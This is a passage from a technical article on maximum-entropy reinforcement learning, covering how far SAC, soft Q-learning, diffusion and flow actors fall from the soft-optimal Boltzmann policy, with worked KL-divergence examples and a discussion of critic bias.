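The average is over the states the trained policy visits, with a visit at step t weighted in proportion to γᵗ. The derivation works for any policy, including a neural network policy. *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) repeats the proof, and *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) uses the identity to analyze an IRL method.

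In the ten-action example, the actor that always takes the same action is 0.61 nats from the soft-optimal policy in the first state and 2.30 nats in the second, which it reaches 27% of the time. There is no discount, so the expected total divergence is 0.61 + 0.27 × 2.30 = 1.23 nats. Multiplying by α = 0.2 gives a shortfall of 0.25, which matches the difference between the best soft return, 1.31, and the actor's, 1.06.

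In longer tasks, the same shortfall can correspond to very different distances, depending on the temperature α. If γ = 0.99 and the best agent earns about 1 per step, its discounted total is about 100, so an agent that falls short by 10 loses a tenth of it. At α = 0.2, that agent's average divergence from the soft-optimal policy is 10 × 0.01/0.2 = 0.5 nats, about the same as choosing 50–50 where the soft-optimal policy chooses 90–10. At α = 0.02, it is 5 nats, which an agent could reach by always taking an action that the soft-optimal policy takes 0.7% of the time.

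### Why a high return is weak evidence

A high return is therefore weak evidence of a close fit when the temperature is low. Suppose an agent chooses forever between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.98, with α = 0.02 and γ = 0.99. The soft-optimal policy takes the better action 73% of the time and has a soft return of 100.63. An agent that always takes the better action has a soft return of 100, which is less than 1% lower. Its reverse KL divergence from the soft-optimal policy is only 0.31 nats, but the forward KL divergence is infinite because the agent never takes an action that the soft-optimal policy takes 27% of the time.

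Benchmark scores usually leave out the entropy bonus, which makes them even less informative about fit. On reward alone, the deterministic agent scores 100 and the soft-optimal policy 99.46, so the deterministic agent would rank higher despite its worse fit.

The return also carries no information about states that the agent never visits, because the policy there could be anything without changing either side of the identity. States that the agent reaches only late in an episode count for little. At γ = 0.99, a visit at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of the first step. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a low temperature narrows the range of states an agent covers. So a lower temperature weakens the evidence from returns in two ways, because a given mismatch lowers the return by less and the average leaves out more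 states.

The identity requires the best possible soft return, which is unknown for most tasks. Comparing an agent with a better one still gives a lower bound on the worse agent's distance. If two agents trained with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99 differ by 10 in soft return, the worse one must be at least 0.5 nats from the soft-optimal policy on average. Both scores must include the entropy bonus at the same temperature. The comparison doesn't show how far the better agent is from the soft-optimal policy.

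### Solving a small problem exactly

If the task has few states and actions and known transition probabilities, soft Q-iteration gives the soft-optimal policy to any desired precision. The researcher can then compute both KL divergences in every state, including those the agent never visits.

Mei and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a problem with one state, 20 actions and random rewards between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 0.2, they adjusted a table of action preferences for 50,000 steps using the exact gradient of the soft return. The shortfall in soft return fell toward zero. With one state and no discount, this shortfall divided by 0.2 equals the reverse KL divergence from the Boltzmann target, so the policy approached that target. The experiment left out the critic, sampling noise and policy network, each of which can keep a SAC agent from reaching its target.

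A researcher could train SAC or SQL on a small problem and compare the learned policy with the exact solution in the same way. This doesn't work when the table of states is too large or the dynamics are unknown. A good match on a small problem is also limited evidence of how close the match would be on a robot with continuous states and actions.

### Integrating over the actions

With continuous actions, the actor–critic gap is hard to measure because it depends on the normalizing constant Z, the integral of exp(Q/α) over all actions. The actor's training loss in SAC doesn't measure this gap, because Haarnoja and colleagues leave log Z out of it. The loss can therefore fall because the actor fits better or because the critic's values have risen.

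With one or two action dimensions, the researcher can compute Z at a fixed state by evaluating the critic on a grid of actions and summing exp(Q/α) times the size of each grid cell. The reverse KL divergence is then the average of log π − Q/α + log Z over actions sampled from the actor.

Chan and colleagues used this approach in toy problems, with 1,024 points along a single action dimension. In one problem, where the reward had two peaks, they mapped the KL divergence for a range of Gaussian policies at several temperatures. They used the true action values, so the critic contributed no error.

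The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions. With 1,024 grid points per dimension, two dimensions need about a million evaluations per state, and three need about a billion. A coarser grid needs fewer evaluations but can miss a narrow peak, and peaks become narrower as the temperature falls.

With more action dimensions, a researcher could estimate Z from random samples, as SQL does during training. If the samples come from the actor, they may miss actions that have high Q-values but low probability under the actor. The estimate of Z would then be too low, and the gap would look smaller than it is. Even an exact integral gives only the distance to the Boltzmann policy defined by the critic, so it can't reveal errors in the critic itself.

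### Path consistency

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive a test that needs no integral over actions. It checks the agent's log-probabilities against the rewards. In a task with deterministic dynamics, the soft-optimal policy satisfies

V(s) − γ V(s′) = r(s,a) − α log π(a|s)

for every state and action, including actions that the agent rarely takes. The residual is the difference between the two sides. Nachum and colleagues also prove the converse: if a policy and a value function satisfy the equation everywhere, they are the soft-optimal policy and its soft value. An actor that fits a wrong critic therefore can't pass this test everywhere, even though its actor–critic gap is zero.

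When r − α log π is summed with discounting over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, as in Gleave and Toyer's derivation, and a finished episode ends with a value of zero. So if a soft-optimal agent always starts in the same state, this sum must be the same for every complete episode, whichever actions the agent took.

In the original ten-action example, an episode that begins with L under the soft-optimal policy gives 1 − 0.2 × log 0.21 = 1.31. An episode that begins with R gives 0.8 − 0.2 × log 0.79 − 0.2 × log 0.1, which is also 1.31. Under the hard-Boltzmann policy, the totals are 1.06 for L and 1.52 for R. The test can therefore distinguish the two policies without a solution to the task.

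The researcher needs the reward, the temperature and the exact log-probability of each action. The test also needs a value function unless it uses complete episodes from one starting state, and an inaccurate value function produces large residuals even when the policy is right. A few recorded episodes are not enough, because the equation must also hold for unlikely actions and in unusual states. The researcher should force the agent to take those actions and start it in those states.

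When the dynamics are random, the equation holds only on average over next states, and Nachum and colleagues note that squaring individual residuals gives a biased estimate. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 1, and γ is close to 1. Even a perfect agent then has residuals of about ±0.5, which an observer could mistake for errors of 2.5 nats in the log-probability at α = 0.2. If the simulator can return to the same state, the researcher can repeat the action many times and average the residuals before squaring them.

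Mei and colleagues give bounds that link residuals to KL divergence. Together with the identity, these imply that if no residual exceeds ε in any state, the average divergence from the trained policy to the soft-optimal one is at most ε²/(2α²). For ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.125 nats at α = 0.2 and 12.5 nats at α = 0.02, where it is practically useless. It applies to finite action sets and assumes that the residuals use the trained policy's exact soft values, which a neural-network critic only estimates.

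### Effective temperature

A KL divergence measures the size of a mismatch but not its form. The actor may rank the actions correctly but put too much probability on the best ones, or it may rank them incorrectly. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) rearranges the Boltzmann formula to express Q-values in terms of log-probabilities.

In a Boltzmann policy, the log-odds between two actions equal their difference in Q-value divided by α, so a regression can distinguish a policy with a different temperature from one that isn't Boltzmann. For many pairs of actions in one state, the researcher fits a line through the origin that predicts the difference in log-probability from the difference in Q-value. The inverse of the slope is the effective temperature in that state, and the scatter around the line shows how far the policy is from any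 Boltzmann policy over those values. For example, if two actions differ by 0.2 in value and the agent takes the better one 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 2 and the effective temperature is about 0.1, whatever α was in training.

The result depends on which Q-values go into the regression. If the critic doubles every true difference in value and the actor fits the critic, the regression gives an effective temperature of α with the critic's values but α/2 with the true ones. Only a regression on the true soft Q-values tests for soft optimality. If the effective temperature varies between states, no single β describes the agent.

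The regression needs at least three actions, because a line always fits two points perfectly. It becomes unreliable when the actions have almost the same value, since small errors in the Q-values can then be larger than the real differences. Random errors also flatten the fitted line, which makes the agent look more random than it is.

A Gaussian actor's log-probability is a quadratic function of the action. If the critic's values have another shape, the slope of log-probability against value depends on which actions the researcher samples, so a single slope per state can be misleading.

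### What researchers have measured

Published evaluations of SAC and SQL mostly report returns, sometimes with plots of sampled actions or paths, such as those from SQL's four-goal task. Chan and colleagues computed KL divergences in their toy problems but compared agents by performance on standard benchmarks, where training the actor with forward instead of reverse KL made little difference. They suggest the critic's Boltzmann policy may usually have a single peak in these tasks, which a Gaussian could fit well. This explanation is plausible, but similar returns don't establish it. Their benchmarks included Pendulum, with one action dimension, and Reacher and Swimmer, with two, which is few enough to check the explanation directly by numerical integration.

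Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic*, come closer to a direct check. They studied Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three action dimensions, at two points during the training of their own variant of SAC. They integrated exp(Q/α) over all three dimensions and plotted the resulting distribution next to the Gaussian policies produced by SAC's usual update and by an update based on forward KL. The usual update left the policy visibly further from the critic's Boltzmann policy than the forward-KL update did.

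This is evidence of a gap between actor and critic on a standard benchmark, but weak evidence about the gap's typical size, because the comparison relies on plots of a few distributions rather than KL values averaged over many states. It also favors the forward-KL update, which directly targets the mean and variance of the critic's Boltzmann policy, while SAC's usual update takes only one gradient step toward its own best fit. The comparison uses the learned critic, so it doesn't measure how far either policy was from the soft-optimal one.

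## What the policy network can represent

An actor can match the critic's Boltzmann policy only if its network can represent that distribution. SAC's standard actor outputs a Gaussian, squashed to keep actions within limits. Soft Q-learning's sampling network is more flexible but introduces other errors. Many recent agents use diffusion models as actors.

### The actor update as a projection

For a fixed critic and state, SAC's actor update moves toward the distribution with the smallest reverse KL divergence to the critic's Boltzmann policy, among those the policy network can output. This amounts to projecting the Boltzmann policy onto the set of distributions the network can output. If this set includes the Boltzmann policy itself, the projection is exact and the actor–critic gap can reach zero.

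Dong, Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy*, infer that a more expressive set of policies brings the agent closer to the soft-optimal policy. The soft-return identity supports this inference, because enlarging the set cannot lower the highest soft return among its policies, and so cannot raise the best policy's average reverse KL divergence from the soft-optimal one. The same applies to the trained agent only if the critic is accurate and training finds the best policy in the set.

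A Gaussian is exactly right when the critic's values are quadratic in the action:

Q(a) = Q₀ − (k/2)(a − a₀)²

If the Q-function is quadratic in the action, with a peak at a₀ and curvature k, dividing it by α and taking the exponential gives a Gaussian with mean a₀ and variance α/k. With k = 20 and α = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.1. A sharper peak or a lower temperature makes the policy narrower.

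With several action dimensions, the policy network may be unable to represent the Boltzmann policy well, even when the action values are quadratic and the policy has a single peak. Zhang and colleagues note in their work on Bidirectional SAC that implementations usually give each dimension its own standard deviation and leave out correlations between dimensions. Suppose a robot has two motors that should push about equally hard, and the Boltzmann policy is a Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The closest uncorrelated Gaussian in reverse KL has only 44% of the correct standard deviation in each dimension, and the remaining divergence is 0.83 nats.

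### Two peaks

Now suppose the critic's Q-function has equal maxima at the actions −0.5 and 0.5, with the same curvature and temperature as before. The Boltzmann policy then has two narrow peaks of equal weight, each five standard deviations from the midpoint between them.

A Gaussian that covers one peak has twice the target's density at nearly every action drawn from it, so its reverse KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Its forward KL divergence is about 24 nats, because that average is taken over the target's actions, half of which lie at the other peak, where this Gaussian has almost no density.

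The Gaussian that minimizes forward KL has the same mean and variance as the target, so it is centered between the two peaks and spreads over both. About 61% of its actions fall more than two peak-widths from the nearest peak, where the critic's values are low.

| Gaussian actor | Standard deviation | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Soft return lost in this state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
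| On one peak | 0.1 | 0.69 | 24 | 0.14 |
| Across both peaks | 0.51 | 3.7 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

SAC minimizes reverse KL, so its actor should settle on one peak when the Boltzmann policy has two equal ones. That is the better choice for earning soft return, but the agent will almost never take the actions near the other peak, which the Boltzmann policy takes half the time.

If the peaks have unequal weights, an actor that covers a peak of weight w has a reverse KL divergence of −log w. With weights of 73% and 27%, the divergence is 0.31 nats on the larger peak and 1.31 on the smaller. Both positions are local minima, so gradient descent can leave the actor on the smaller peak. Dong and colleagues warn that a Gaussian actor can get stuck because it stops exploring actions whose value is only slightly lower.

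A second peak matters much less when its value is clearly lower. If the peaks are equally wide and one is lower by 3α, it holds only 5% of the probability, and missing it adds 0.05 nats of KL divergence. A Gaussian misses a large part of the target only when separate peaks have values within a few α of each other.

### Choosing the direction of the divergence

Chan and colleagues prove that lowering the forward KL divergence can make a policy worse. In the two-peak example, moving the actor from one peak to the middle cuts the forward KL from 24 nats to 0.94 but lowers the soft return by another 0.6. They also show that, with exact values, reducing a suitably weighted average of the reverse KL over states is enough to improve the policy. Reducing the forward KL guarantees improvement only if the reduction is large enough and further assumptions hold.

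In experiments on small problems with continuous actions, reverse KL converged faster but sometimes to a poor local solution. The best forward-KL policy could be worse than the best reverse-KL one, particularly when the entropy bonus was large. In a maze with neural-network policies, forward KL kept the action distribution wider, and the agent explored more.

Chan and colleagues suggest that returns on standard benchmarks are similar because the targets have a single peak. Targets with several peaks of clearly unequal value could also produce similar returns. If the second peak in the example were lower by 6α, it would hold 0.25% of the probability and widen the forward-KL Gaussian by only about 12%. In either case, both versions could still fit the target badly by missing correlations between action dimensions.

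Bidirectional SAC combines forward and reverse KL. A Gaussian with no correlations between action dimensions minimizes forward KL when it matches the Boltzmann policy's mean and variance in each dimension. Zhang and colleagues build a critic with a separate subnetwork for each dimension, which lets them estimate these means and variances with one-dimensional integrals. An extra subnetwork takes the whole action as input and accounts for interactions between dimensions. The actor then minimizes reverse KL plus a penalty on its squared distance from the estimated mean and variance.

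The combined agent earned up to 30% more reward than the baselines. A version that used only forward KL did well on simpler robots, such as Hopper, but was mediocre or worse on some complex ones. The earlier Hopper plots cover only the forward-KL update, so they don't show that the combined agent fits its target better. If the target had two equal peaks, the combined agent's penalty would pull the actor toward the middle, away from the reverse-KL solution.

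Zhang and colleagues also found that optimization can fail even when an exact match is possible. They fitted one Gaussian to another with 8,000 rounds of gradient descent on the reverse KL divergence, and the result still had the wrong mean and spread. In one dimension this loss has a single minimum, so the failure must come from the step size, sampling noise or stopping too early. An actor can therefore fall short of the best distribution its network can represent.

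### The restriction also changes the critic

SAC's critic learns the soft Q-function of the current actor, so a restricted actor lowers the values of the states where the restriction matters. In the two-peak example, the actor's soft value is α ln 2, or 0.14, below the maximum. Ignoring the discount, this lowers the Q-value of the action that leads to this state by the same amount.

Suppose that in the previous state the soft-optimal policy would enter the two-peak state half the time. The critic's value for entering it is now α ln 2 lower, which halves the odds, so the agent enters it only a third of the time. If two such states follow one another, the odds fall to a quarter, and after ten they fall to about one in a thousand. The same feedback contributed to SAC's overshoot in the toy problem of Zhang, Chang and Gao.

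The actor–critic gap in that earlier state can be zero all the same.

### Squashed actions

Most simulated robots accept actions only within fixed limits, such as −1 to 1, while a Gaussian has no limits. SAC therefore draws a number u from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and uses a = tanh(u) as the action. The function tanh is nearly linear around zero and flattens out toward −1 and 1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces*, give the density of the resulting action:

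p(a) = N( artanh(a); μ, σ² ) / (1 − a²)

Here N is the Gaussian density and artanh is the inverse of tanh. Dividing by 1 − a² accounts for how tanh compresses values near the limits. At a = 0.9, this multiplies the density by 5.3, so leaving it out would make the computed density much too low near the limits.

This factor also moves the most probable action. Setting the derivative of log p to zero gives

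u = μ + 2σ² tanh(u)

for the value of u at the peak. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the solution is u = 1.45, so the most probable action is 0.90. The usual evaluation rule, which takes tanh(μ), gives 0.76.

Squashing changes which distributions the actor can produce, but the training loss is still correct because standard SAC includes the factor in it. The exact match for quadratic values becomes approximate, although it stays close if the policy is narrow and away from the action limits. A squashed Gaussian's density also falls to zero at the limits, while a Boltzmann policy with finite values has positive density there.

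In other cases squashing makes the actor more flexible. When μ = 0, the distribution at σ = 0.87 is within about 0.01 nats of uniform over the whole range, and any σ above 0.71 gives it two peaks. At σ = 1 the peaks lie at −0.96 and 0.96, which could suit a task where the best actions are full power in either direction. The actor still cannot produce peaks at −0.5 and 0.5 as narrow as those in the earlier example.

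Chen and colleagues tested a corrected SAC on four tasks with a simulated humanoid that has 61 action dimensions. In each dimension, the corrected version evaluates the density at about 5,000 values and takes the most probable one. It earned more reward than standard SAC on all four tasks.

This rule is reasonable if the actor matches the critic's Boltzmann policy, because the most probable action then also has the highest value. But the correction changes only how the agent chooses a deterministic action after training, so the higher rewards are not evidence that the stochastic policy fits its target any better.

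### Discrete actions remove this gap

With finitely many actions, the network can output one number per action, take exponentials and normalize them. A network of this form can represent any distribution that gives every action some probability, including every Boltzmann policy. The agent can also skip the actor and compute the Boltzmann policy directly from the critic, as SQL does for discrete actions.

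When the network can match the target exactly, forward and reverse KL are minimized by the same policy. Consistent with this, Chan and colleagues found no significant difference between them with discrete actions. With discrete actions the network can represent the target, but the critic can still be wrong, and a separate actor can still lag behind the critic.

Dividing continuous actions into bins extends this solution only to small problems. Eleven levels for each of six motors make about 1.8 million combinations. The agent could choose each motor's level independently, but then it again could not represent correlations between motors.

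### SQL's sampling network

The network that soft Q-learning uses to sample continuous actions can produce almost any distribution, including one with several peaks. It is hard to train because the density of its actions is hard to compute.

Messaoud, Mokeddem and colleagues (2024), in *S2AC*, give the formula behind SQL's solution, Stein variational gradient descent. In a batch of m actions for one state, each action moves in the direction

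Δ(aᵢ) = (1/m) Σⱼ [ κ(aᵢ,aⱼ) ∇Q(aⱼ)/α + ∇κ(aᵢ,aⱼ) ]

The kernel κ is large when two actions are close together. The first term moves each action uphill, using the slopes at nearby actions as well as its own. The second term, in which the gradient is with respect to aⱼ, pushes the actions apart.

The program adjusts the network's parameters so that the same noise would produce actions shifted in these directions, rather than using the moved actions directly. Messaoud and colleagues warn that this kind of training is usually unstable and prone to mode collapse, in which the network produces only some of the target's peaks. They compare this failure to the well-known mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, an older method for generating images.

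SQL's critic uses importance sampling to estimate the integral in the soft value V from sampled actions. If the Boltzmann policy is concentrated in a small region, few samples land there and the estimate varies widely between batches.

This gets much worse with more action dimensions. Suppose the Boltzmann policy is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension, and the program samples uniformly between −1 and 1. Under the usual variance formula, the program needs about 5.6 samples in one dimension to get as much information as one draw from the Boltzmann policy. It needs about 180 in three dimensions, 32,000 in six and a million in eight. Hopper has three action dimensions, the simulated half-cheetah has six and the simulated ant has eight. Better sampling distributions reduce these numbers, but they have to put samples where the values are high.

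The noise also biases the critic, because the logarithm of a noisy average is too low in expectation. SQL therefore tends to underestimate V, and by more in states where the estimate is noisier. SQL earns lower returns than SAC on standard robot tasks, which Messaoud and colleagues attribute to the importance sampling and the unstable sampler.

SQL has one theoretical advantage over SAC, which is that its value estimate doesn't depend on the sampling network's entropy. A sampler that misses a peak therefore doesn't directly lower the critic's value for a state, though it can do so indirectly because the agent collects less experience of the actions the sampler misses.

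SQL's fit is also hard to check, because the path-consistency and effective-temperature tests both need the log-probability of an action, which the sampling network doesn't provide.

### S2AC and the three-goal test

S2AC, the algorithm of Messaoud and colleagues, combines parts of SAC and SQL. The actor draws a batch of actions from a learned Gaussian and then moves them with a few Stein steps, three in the robot experiments. With no steps, S2AC is the same as SAC. Each step changes the actions nearly linearly, so the algorithm can track how the step stretches or compresses the distribution and compute an approximate density. This gives the critic an entropy estimate without importance sampling.

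The density formula depends on the kernel's width. Messaoud and colleagues checked it on a Gaussian whose entropy is 3.41 nats. The estimate was right with moderate widths, but with a very narrow kernel it was wrong even after the actions had converged, and with a very wide one the actions never reached the target. S2AC also discards actions that move more than a few standard deviations from the center of the starting Gaussian, so it can still miss a distant peak.

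Messaoud and colleagues compared agents by placing a point in a plane with two goals on the left and one on the right. Reaching any goal gives the same reward. Going left leaves a further choice between two goals, so it offers more future entropy, and they expected the soft-optimal policy to favor the left. They plotted 20 episodes for each agent at several temperatures.

At low temperatures, SAC reached only one of the three goals. It reached all three only at high temperatures, where its movements became less accurate. SQL reached all three about equally often at every temperature. S2AC also reached all three, and went to the two left-hand goals more often as the temperature rose. A version of SAC with a normalizing flow, which passes noise through a chain of invertible transformations, showed the same trend but missed some goals at low temperatures.

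The SAC result is strong evidence that a Gaussian actor can miss most of a multi-peaked target. The comparison between SQL and S2AC is harder to interpret. Messaoud and colleagues conclude that SQL failed to maximize future entropy because it divided its trajectories evenly among the goals. But an even division already sends two thirds of them to the left. In a simplified version of the task, with no discount, deterministic movement and equally many equally good routes to each goal, the soft-optimal policy would send exactly a third to each goal at any temperature. In the real environment, the soft-optimal policy may send a larger share to the left, but only an exact solution could show how much larger. Without one, the test can't show which agent was closer to the soft-optimal policy. With 20 episodes, a difference of two or three trajectories could also be due to chance.

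In another test, the researchers put an obstacle on the way to one of the left-hand goals. As the training temperature rose, more of S2AC's trajectories reached a goal after hitting the obstacle, while many of SAC's failed to reach one. This shows a practical benefit of a varied policy, though any sufficiently varied policy might have the same benefit.

S2AC got higher returns than SQL on all five simulated robots and higher returns than SAC on four. It took between 4.5 and 8.4 times as long as SAC to choose an action, so Messaoud and colleagues trained another network, for use after training, to imitate the Stein steps in a single pass. This network's returns were slightly lower. The actions an observer sees from it approximate those of the trained actor, which itself approximates the critic's Boltzmann policy.

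### Diffusion actors

A diffusion model turns random noise into an action through many small denoising steps. At each step, a network estimates which direction leads toward more probable actions. Image generators learn these directions from examples of the target distribution, but an agent has no examples of its Boltzmann policy. It has only a critic that can score actions, so researchers have had to find other ways to train the network.

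Some diffusion agents don't aim for a Boltzmann policy. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (Thilges, Celik and colleagues, 2026) reviews the alternatives. DIPO moves stored actions up the critic's gradient, then trains the model to imitate them. QVPO weights actions by their value instead of the exponential of their value. A flexible actor trained in one of these ways may learn several good actions but take them in the wrong proportions for a Boltzmann policy.

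Jain and colleagues aim at a Boltzmann policy, but over values without an entropy bonus. To check whether their agent learns it, they trained it to move in a plane for 100 steps, with a reward equal to the log-density of a mixture of 40 Gaussians. They compared the agent's final positions with samples from the mixture, using a statistical distance, maximum mean discrepancy. The agent covered most of the 40 peaks, and its final positions were closer to the samples than SAC's were.

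This test is more informative than comparing returns because it measures the numerical distance from a known reference distribution. But it measures where episodes end rather than how the agent chooses actions. Even a perfect Boltzmann policy might not end its episodes in the mixture's proportions, because its final positions also depend on how many routes lead to each place and on the rewards along the way.

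Jain and colleagues also trained agents in a maze with two goals. Their agent reached both goals, and SAC reached only one. However, they lowered their agent's temperature from 10 to 1 during training, while SAC tuned its temperature automatically. Some of the difference may come from temperature rather than from what each actor can represent.

The MaxEntDP algorithm of Dong and colleagues keeps the entropy bonus, so its target is the soft-optimal policy. To train the network on a noisy action, it samples many possible clean versions of that action and weights each by exp(Q/α). The network learns to predict the weighted average of the noise. This average is biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of samples grows. The critic needs the density of the chosen action, which MaxEntDP approximates by numerical integration over the denoising steps.

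On SQL's four-goal task, MaxEntDP's trajectories spread to all the goals, as the soft-optimal policy's should. The plots don't measure how evenly MaxEntDP chose among the goals or how its actions varied along the way. On standard robot tasks, MaxEntDP matched or beat SAC's returns. When Dong and colleagues removed the entropy bonus from the critic, returns fell on the task they tested. This suggests that the bonus helps training, but it doesn't measure how close the policy came to its target.

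*DIME* (Celik, Li and colleagues, 2025) minimizes a reverse KL divergence over the whole sequence of denoising steps. The target sequence starts from the Boltzmann policy and gradually adds noise. The divergence over sequences is never smaller than the divergence over final actions, so reducing it to zero would make the actor match the Boltzmann policy exactly.

DIME cannot compute the entropy of the final action, so its critic uses a lower bound. The bound is below the true entropy by the average mismatch between the denoising steps and the reversed noising steps, given the final action, so it is exact when the two match. Otherwise, the critic underestimates the actor's entropy by an amount that varies between states. This is another way for the actor's errors to affect the critic, even if the final actions have the right distribution.

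In an unusually clean comparison, Celik and colleagues replaced the diffusion actor with a Gaussian and kept the rest of the program the same. The diffusion actor got higher returns on a humanoid running task and learned faster on a four-legged one, which they attribute to better exploration. This is good evidence that the more flexible actor was useful, but an agent can explore better without ending up close to its Boltzmann policy.

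Thilges and colleagues also propose an algorithm, AMDP, with a stronger theoretical guarantee. Its training loss has a unique fixed point, where the actor samples exactly from the critic's Boltzmann policy. AMDP records the slope of the critic's values at each final action and trains the network to point in that direction from randomly chosen intermediate steps, without backpropagating through the denoising process. On a simple balancing task, an AMDP update took about one second with either 16 or 128 denoising steps, while the reverse-KL method took ten seconds with 16 steps and 72 seconds with 128.

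AMDP also replaces tanh with the error function, a similar curve related to the Gaussian distribution. With the right scaling, it turns the model's initial Gaussian noise into exactly uniform actions, so an untrained actor starts from maximum entropy. The correction for squashing also drops out of the loss. The change made little difference on simple control tasks but improved returns considerably on humanoid robots.

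The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the required directions and that training reaches the fixed point. The implementation also replaces a continuous process with a limited number of steps and, like DIME, uses a lower bound on entropy in the critic. The main results cover returns and running time across 63 environments. AMDP matched or beat strong baselines on most groups of tasks, which shows that the method scales, but these results don't measure how far its policy is from the Boltzmann policy.

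### Flow actors and the entropy of a path

Flow models also turn noise into an action over several steps, but they usually add no new randomness along the way. In *SAC Flow*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) set out to train such an actor directly with SAC's loss. They found that gradients often grew out of control as they passed back through the steps, so they redesigned the network to prevent this. Their agents matched or beat the baselines on most of the locomotion tasks, sometimes by a wide margin.

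To obtain a density, they add noise at each step and compute the probability of the whole path from the initial noise to the final action. They then use the path's log-probability where SAC uses the action's. This changes the objective, because

entropy of the path = entropy of the action + average entropy of the path given the action

The agent therefore receives a bonus for randomness in the intermediate steps, even when that randomness has no effect on the final action. If the second term were the same for every policy and state, training would still push the agent toward a Boltzmann distribution over actions. If the term varies, training may favor a different distribution, and a perfectly trained actor could differ from the soft-optimal policy however flexible its network is.

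### Choosing the best of several samples

Some of these agents also choose actions differently after training. For evaluation, MaxEntDP samples several actions from its policy and takes the one with the highest value. AMDP can optionally do the same with 16 samples, which raised its returns on humanoid locomotion above those of all the baselines.

Suppose the actor matches a Boltzmann policy that takes the better of two actions 73% of the time. If the agent draws two samples per decision and executes the best one, it takes the better action 93% of the time. With 16 samples, it takes the worse action less than once in a billion decisions. The agent's behavior would then look almost deterministic, even if the actor fitted its target perfectly.

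## Errors in the learned values and unfinished training

Even an actor that matches its critic exactly can deviate from the Boltzmann-rational policy if the critic's values are wrong. The policy divides those values by the temperature before exponentiating them, so at a low temperature small errors in value can cause large errors in probability.

### From value errors to probability errors

Let Q be the optimal soft Q-function and Q̂ the critic's estimate, and suppose that in some state every estimate lies within e of the true value. Under a Boltzmann policy, the log-probability of an action is its value divided by α, minus log Z. The critic's policy π̂ and the soft-optimal policy π* therefore differ by

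log π̂(a) − log π*(a) = ( Q̂(a) − Q(a) )/α − ( log Ẑ − log Z )

The first term is at most e/α in size. Each exponential in Ẑ lies between exp(−e/α) and exp(e/α) times the matching one in Z, so the same holds for the sums, and the second term is also at most e/α. Together this gives

| log π̂(a) − log π*(a) | ≤ 2e/α

With e = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the bound is 5, so a probability can be wrong by a factor of up to about 148 (exp(5)). The worst case is a rare action that the critic overvalues by 0.5 while undervaluing all others by 0.5. If the soft-optimal policy takes that action 0.1% of the time, the critic's policy takes it 13% of the time. At α = 0.02, the bound is 50, which rules out almost nothing. The derivation also works for continuous actions, with probability densities and integrals in place of probabilities and sums.

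Small errors do much less damage. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the KL divergence between the two policies by e²/(2α²) in either direction. With α = 0.2, the bound is 3.1 nats for e = 0.5 but only 0.03 nats for e = 0.05, and at the smaller error no probability is off by more than a factor of 1.65. The critic's error therefore has to be well below the temperature α for the policies to be guaranteed to match closely.

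### Only the differences between actions matter

Overvaluing every action in a state by 3 leaves the policy there unchanged, but it can distort the policy one step earlier. Suppose action A leads to this overvalued state and action B leads to a state with the correct value. The critic's target for A is then too high by 3γ. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.2, this multiplies the odds of A against B by nearly 3 million.

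Differences between action values are often small compared with the values themselves, which makes the differences hard to learn. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for SAC in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*. For example, an agent that receives a reward of about 1 per step at γ = 0.99 has values around 100. An action that lowers the reward by 0.2 and has no later consequences changes the value by only 0.2%. At α = 0.2, the critic must estimate this difference to within α log 2, or about 0.14, to get the action's odds right to within a factor of two. A critic that is accurate to 1% everywhere could still get the odds badly wrong for most such choices.

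### Biases in SAC's critic

Random errors in the values can produce a systematic bias. Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, derive this for ordinary Q-learning, where the training target uses the highest estimate among the next actions. The maximum tends to pick actions with positive errors, so the target is too high on average even if the errors average zero. SAC's target has no maximum, but the actor has a similar effect because it shifts probability toward overvalued actions, and the critic's next targets then average over those actions.

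To counter this, SAC trains two critics and uses the smaller estimate. Duan and colleagues measured the effect on four simulated robots by comparing the critic's estimates with the discounted returns the agents actually collected. The table gives the average relative error between 1.5 and 3 million training iterations.

| Robot | SAC with one critic | SAC with the smaller of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
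| Humanoid | +15.9% | −10.2% |
| Ant | +9.2% | −4.1% |
| Walker2d | +944% | −1.5% |
| HalfCheetah | +1.6% | −1.0% |

The Walker2d figure for one critic had a standard deviation of 684 percentage points across runs. On all four robots, taking the minimum replaced an overestimate with a smaller underestimate.

These percentages measure the level of the values along the agent's own path, so they don't show how wrong the policy is. An equal error in every action's value would not change the policy, but if the critic shrank all values by 10%, the agent would act as if its temperature were 11% higher.

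Taking the minimum also lowers the value estimate more for actions on which the two critics disagree more. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the smaller estimate is too low by 0.56σ on average. Suppose two actions are equally good, but σ is 0.1 for the familiar one and 0.5 for one the agent has rarely tried. At α = 0.2, the average bias alone makes the critic's policy choose the familiar action 76% of the time instead of 50%. The agent then collects even less data on the other action, so the disagreement may persist.

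Some versions of SAC don't have this bias. Kleuker and colleagues take the minimum of the two critics for continuous actions but their mean for discrete ones. Researchers measuring the actor–critic gap should combine the critics as the training code does, because the actor was trained to fit that combination.

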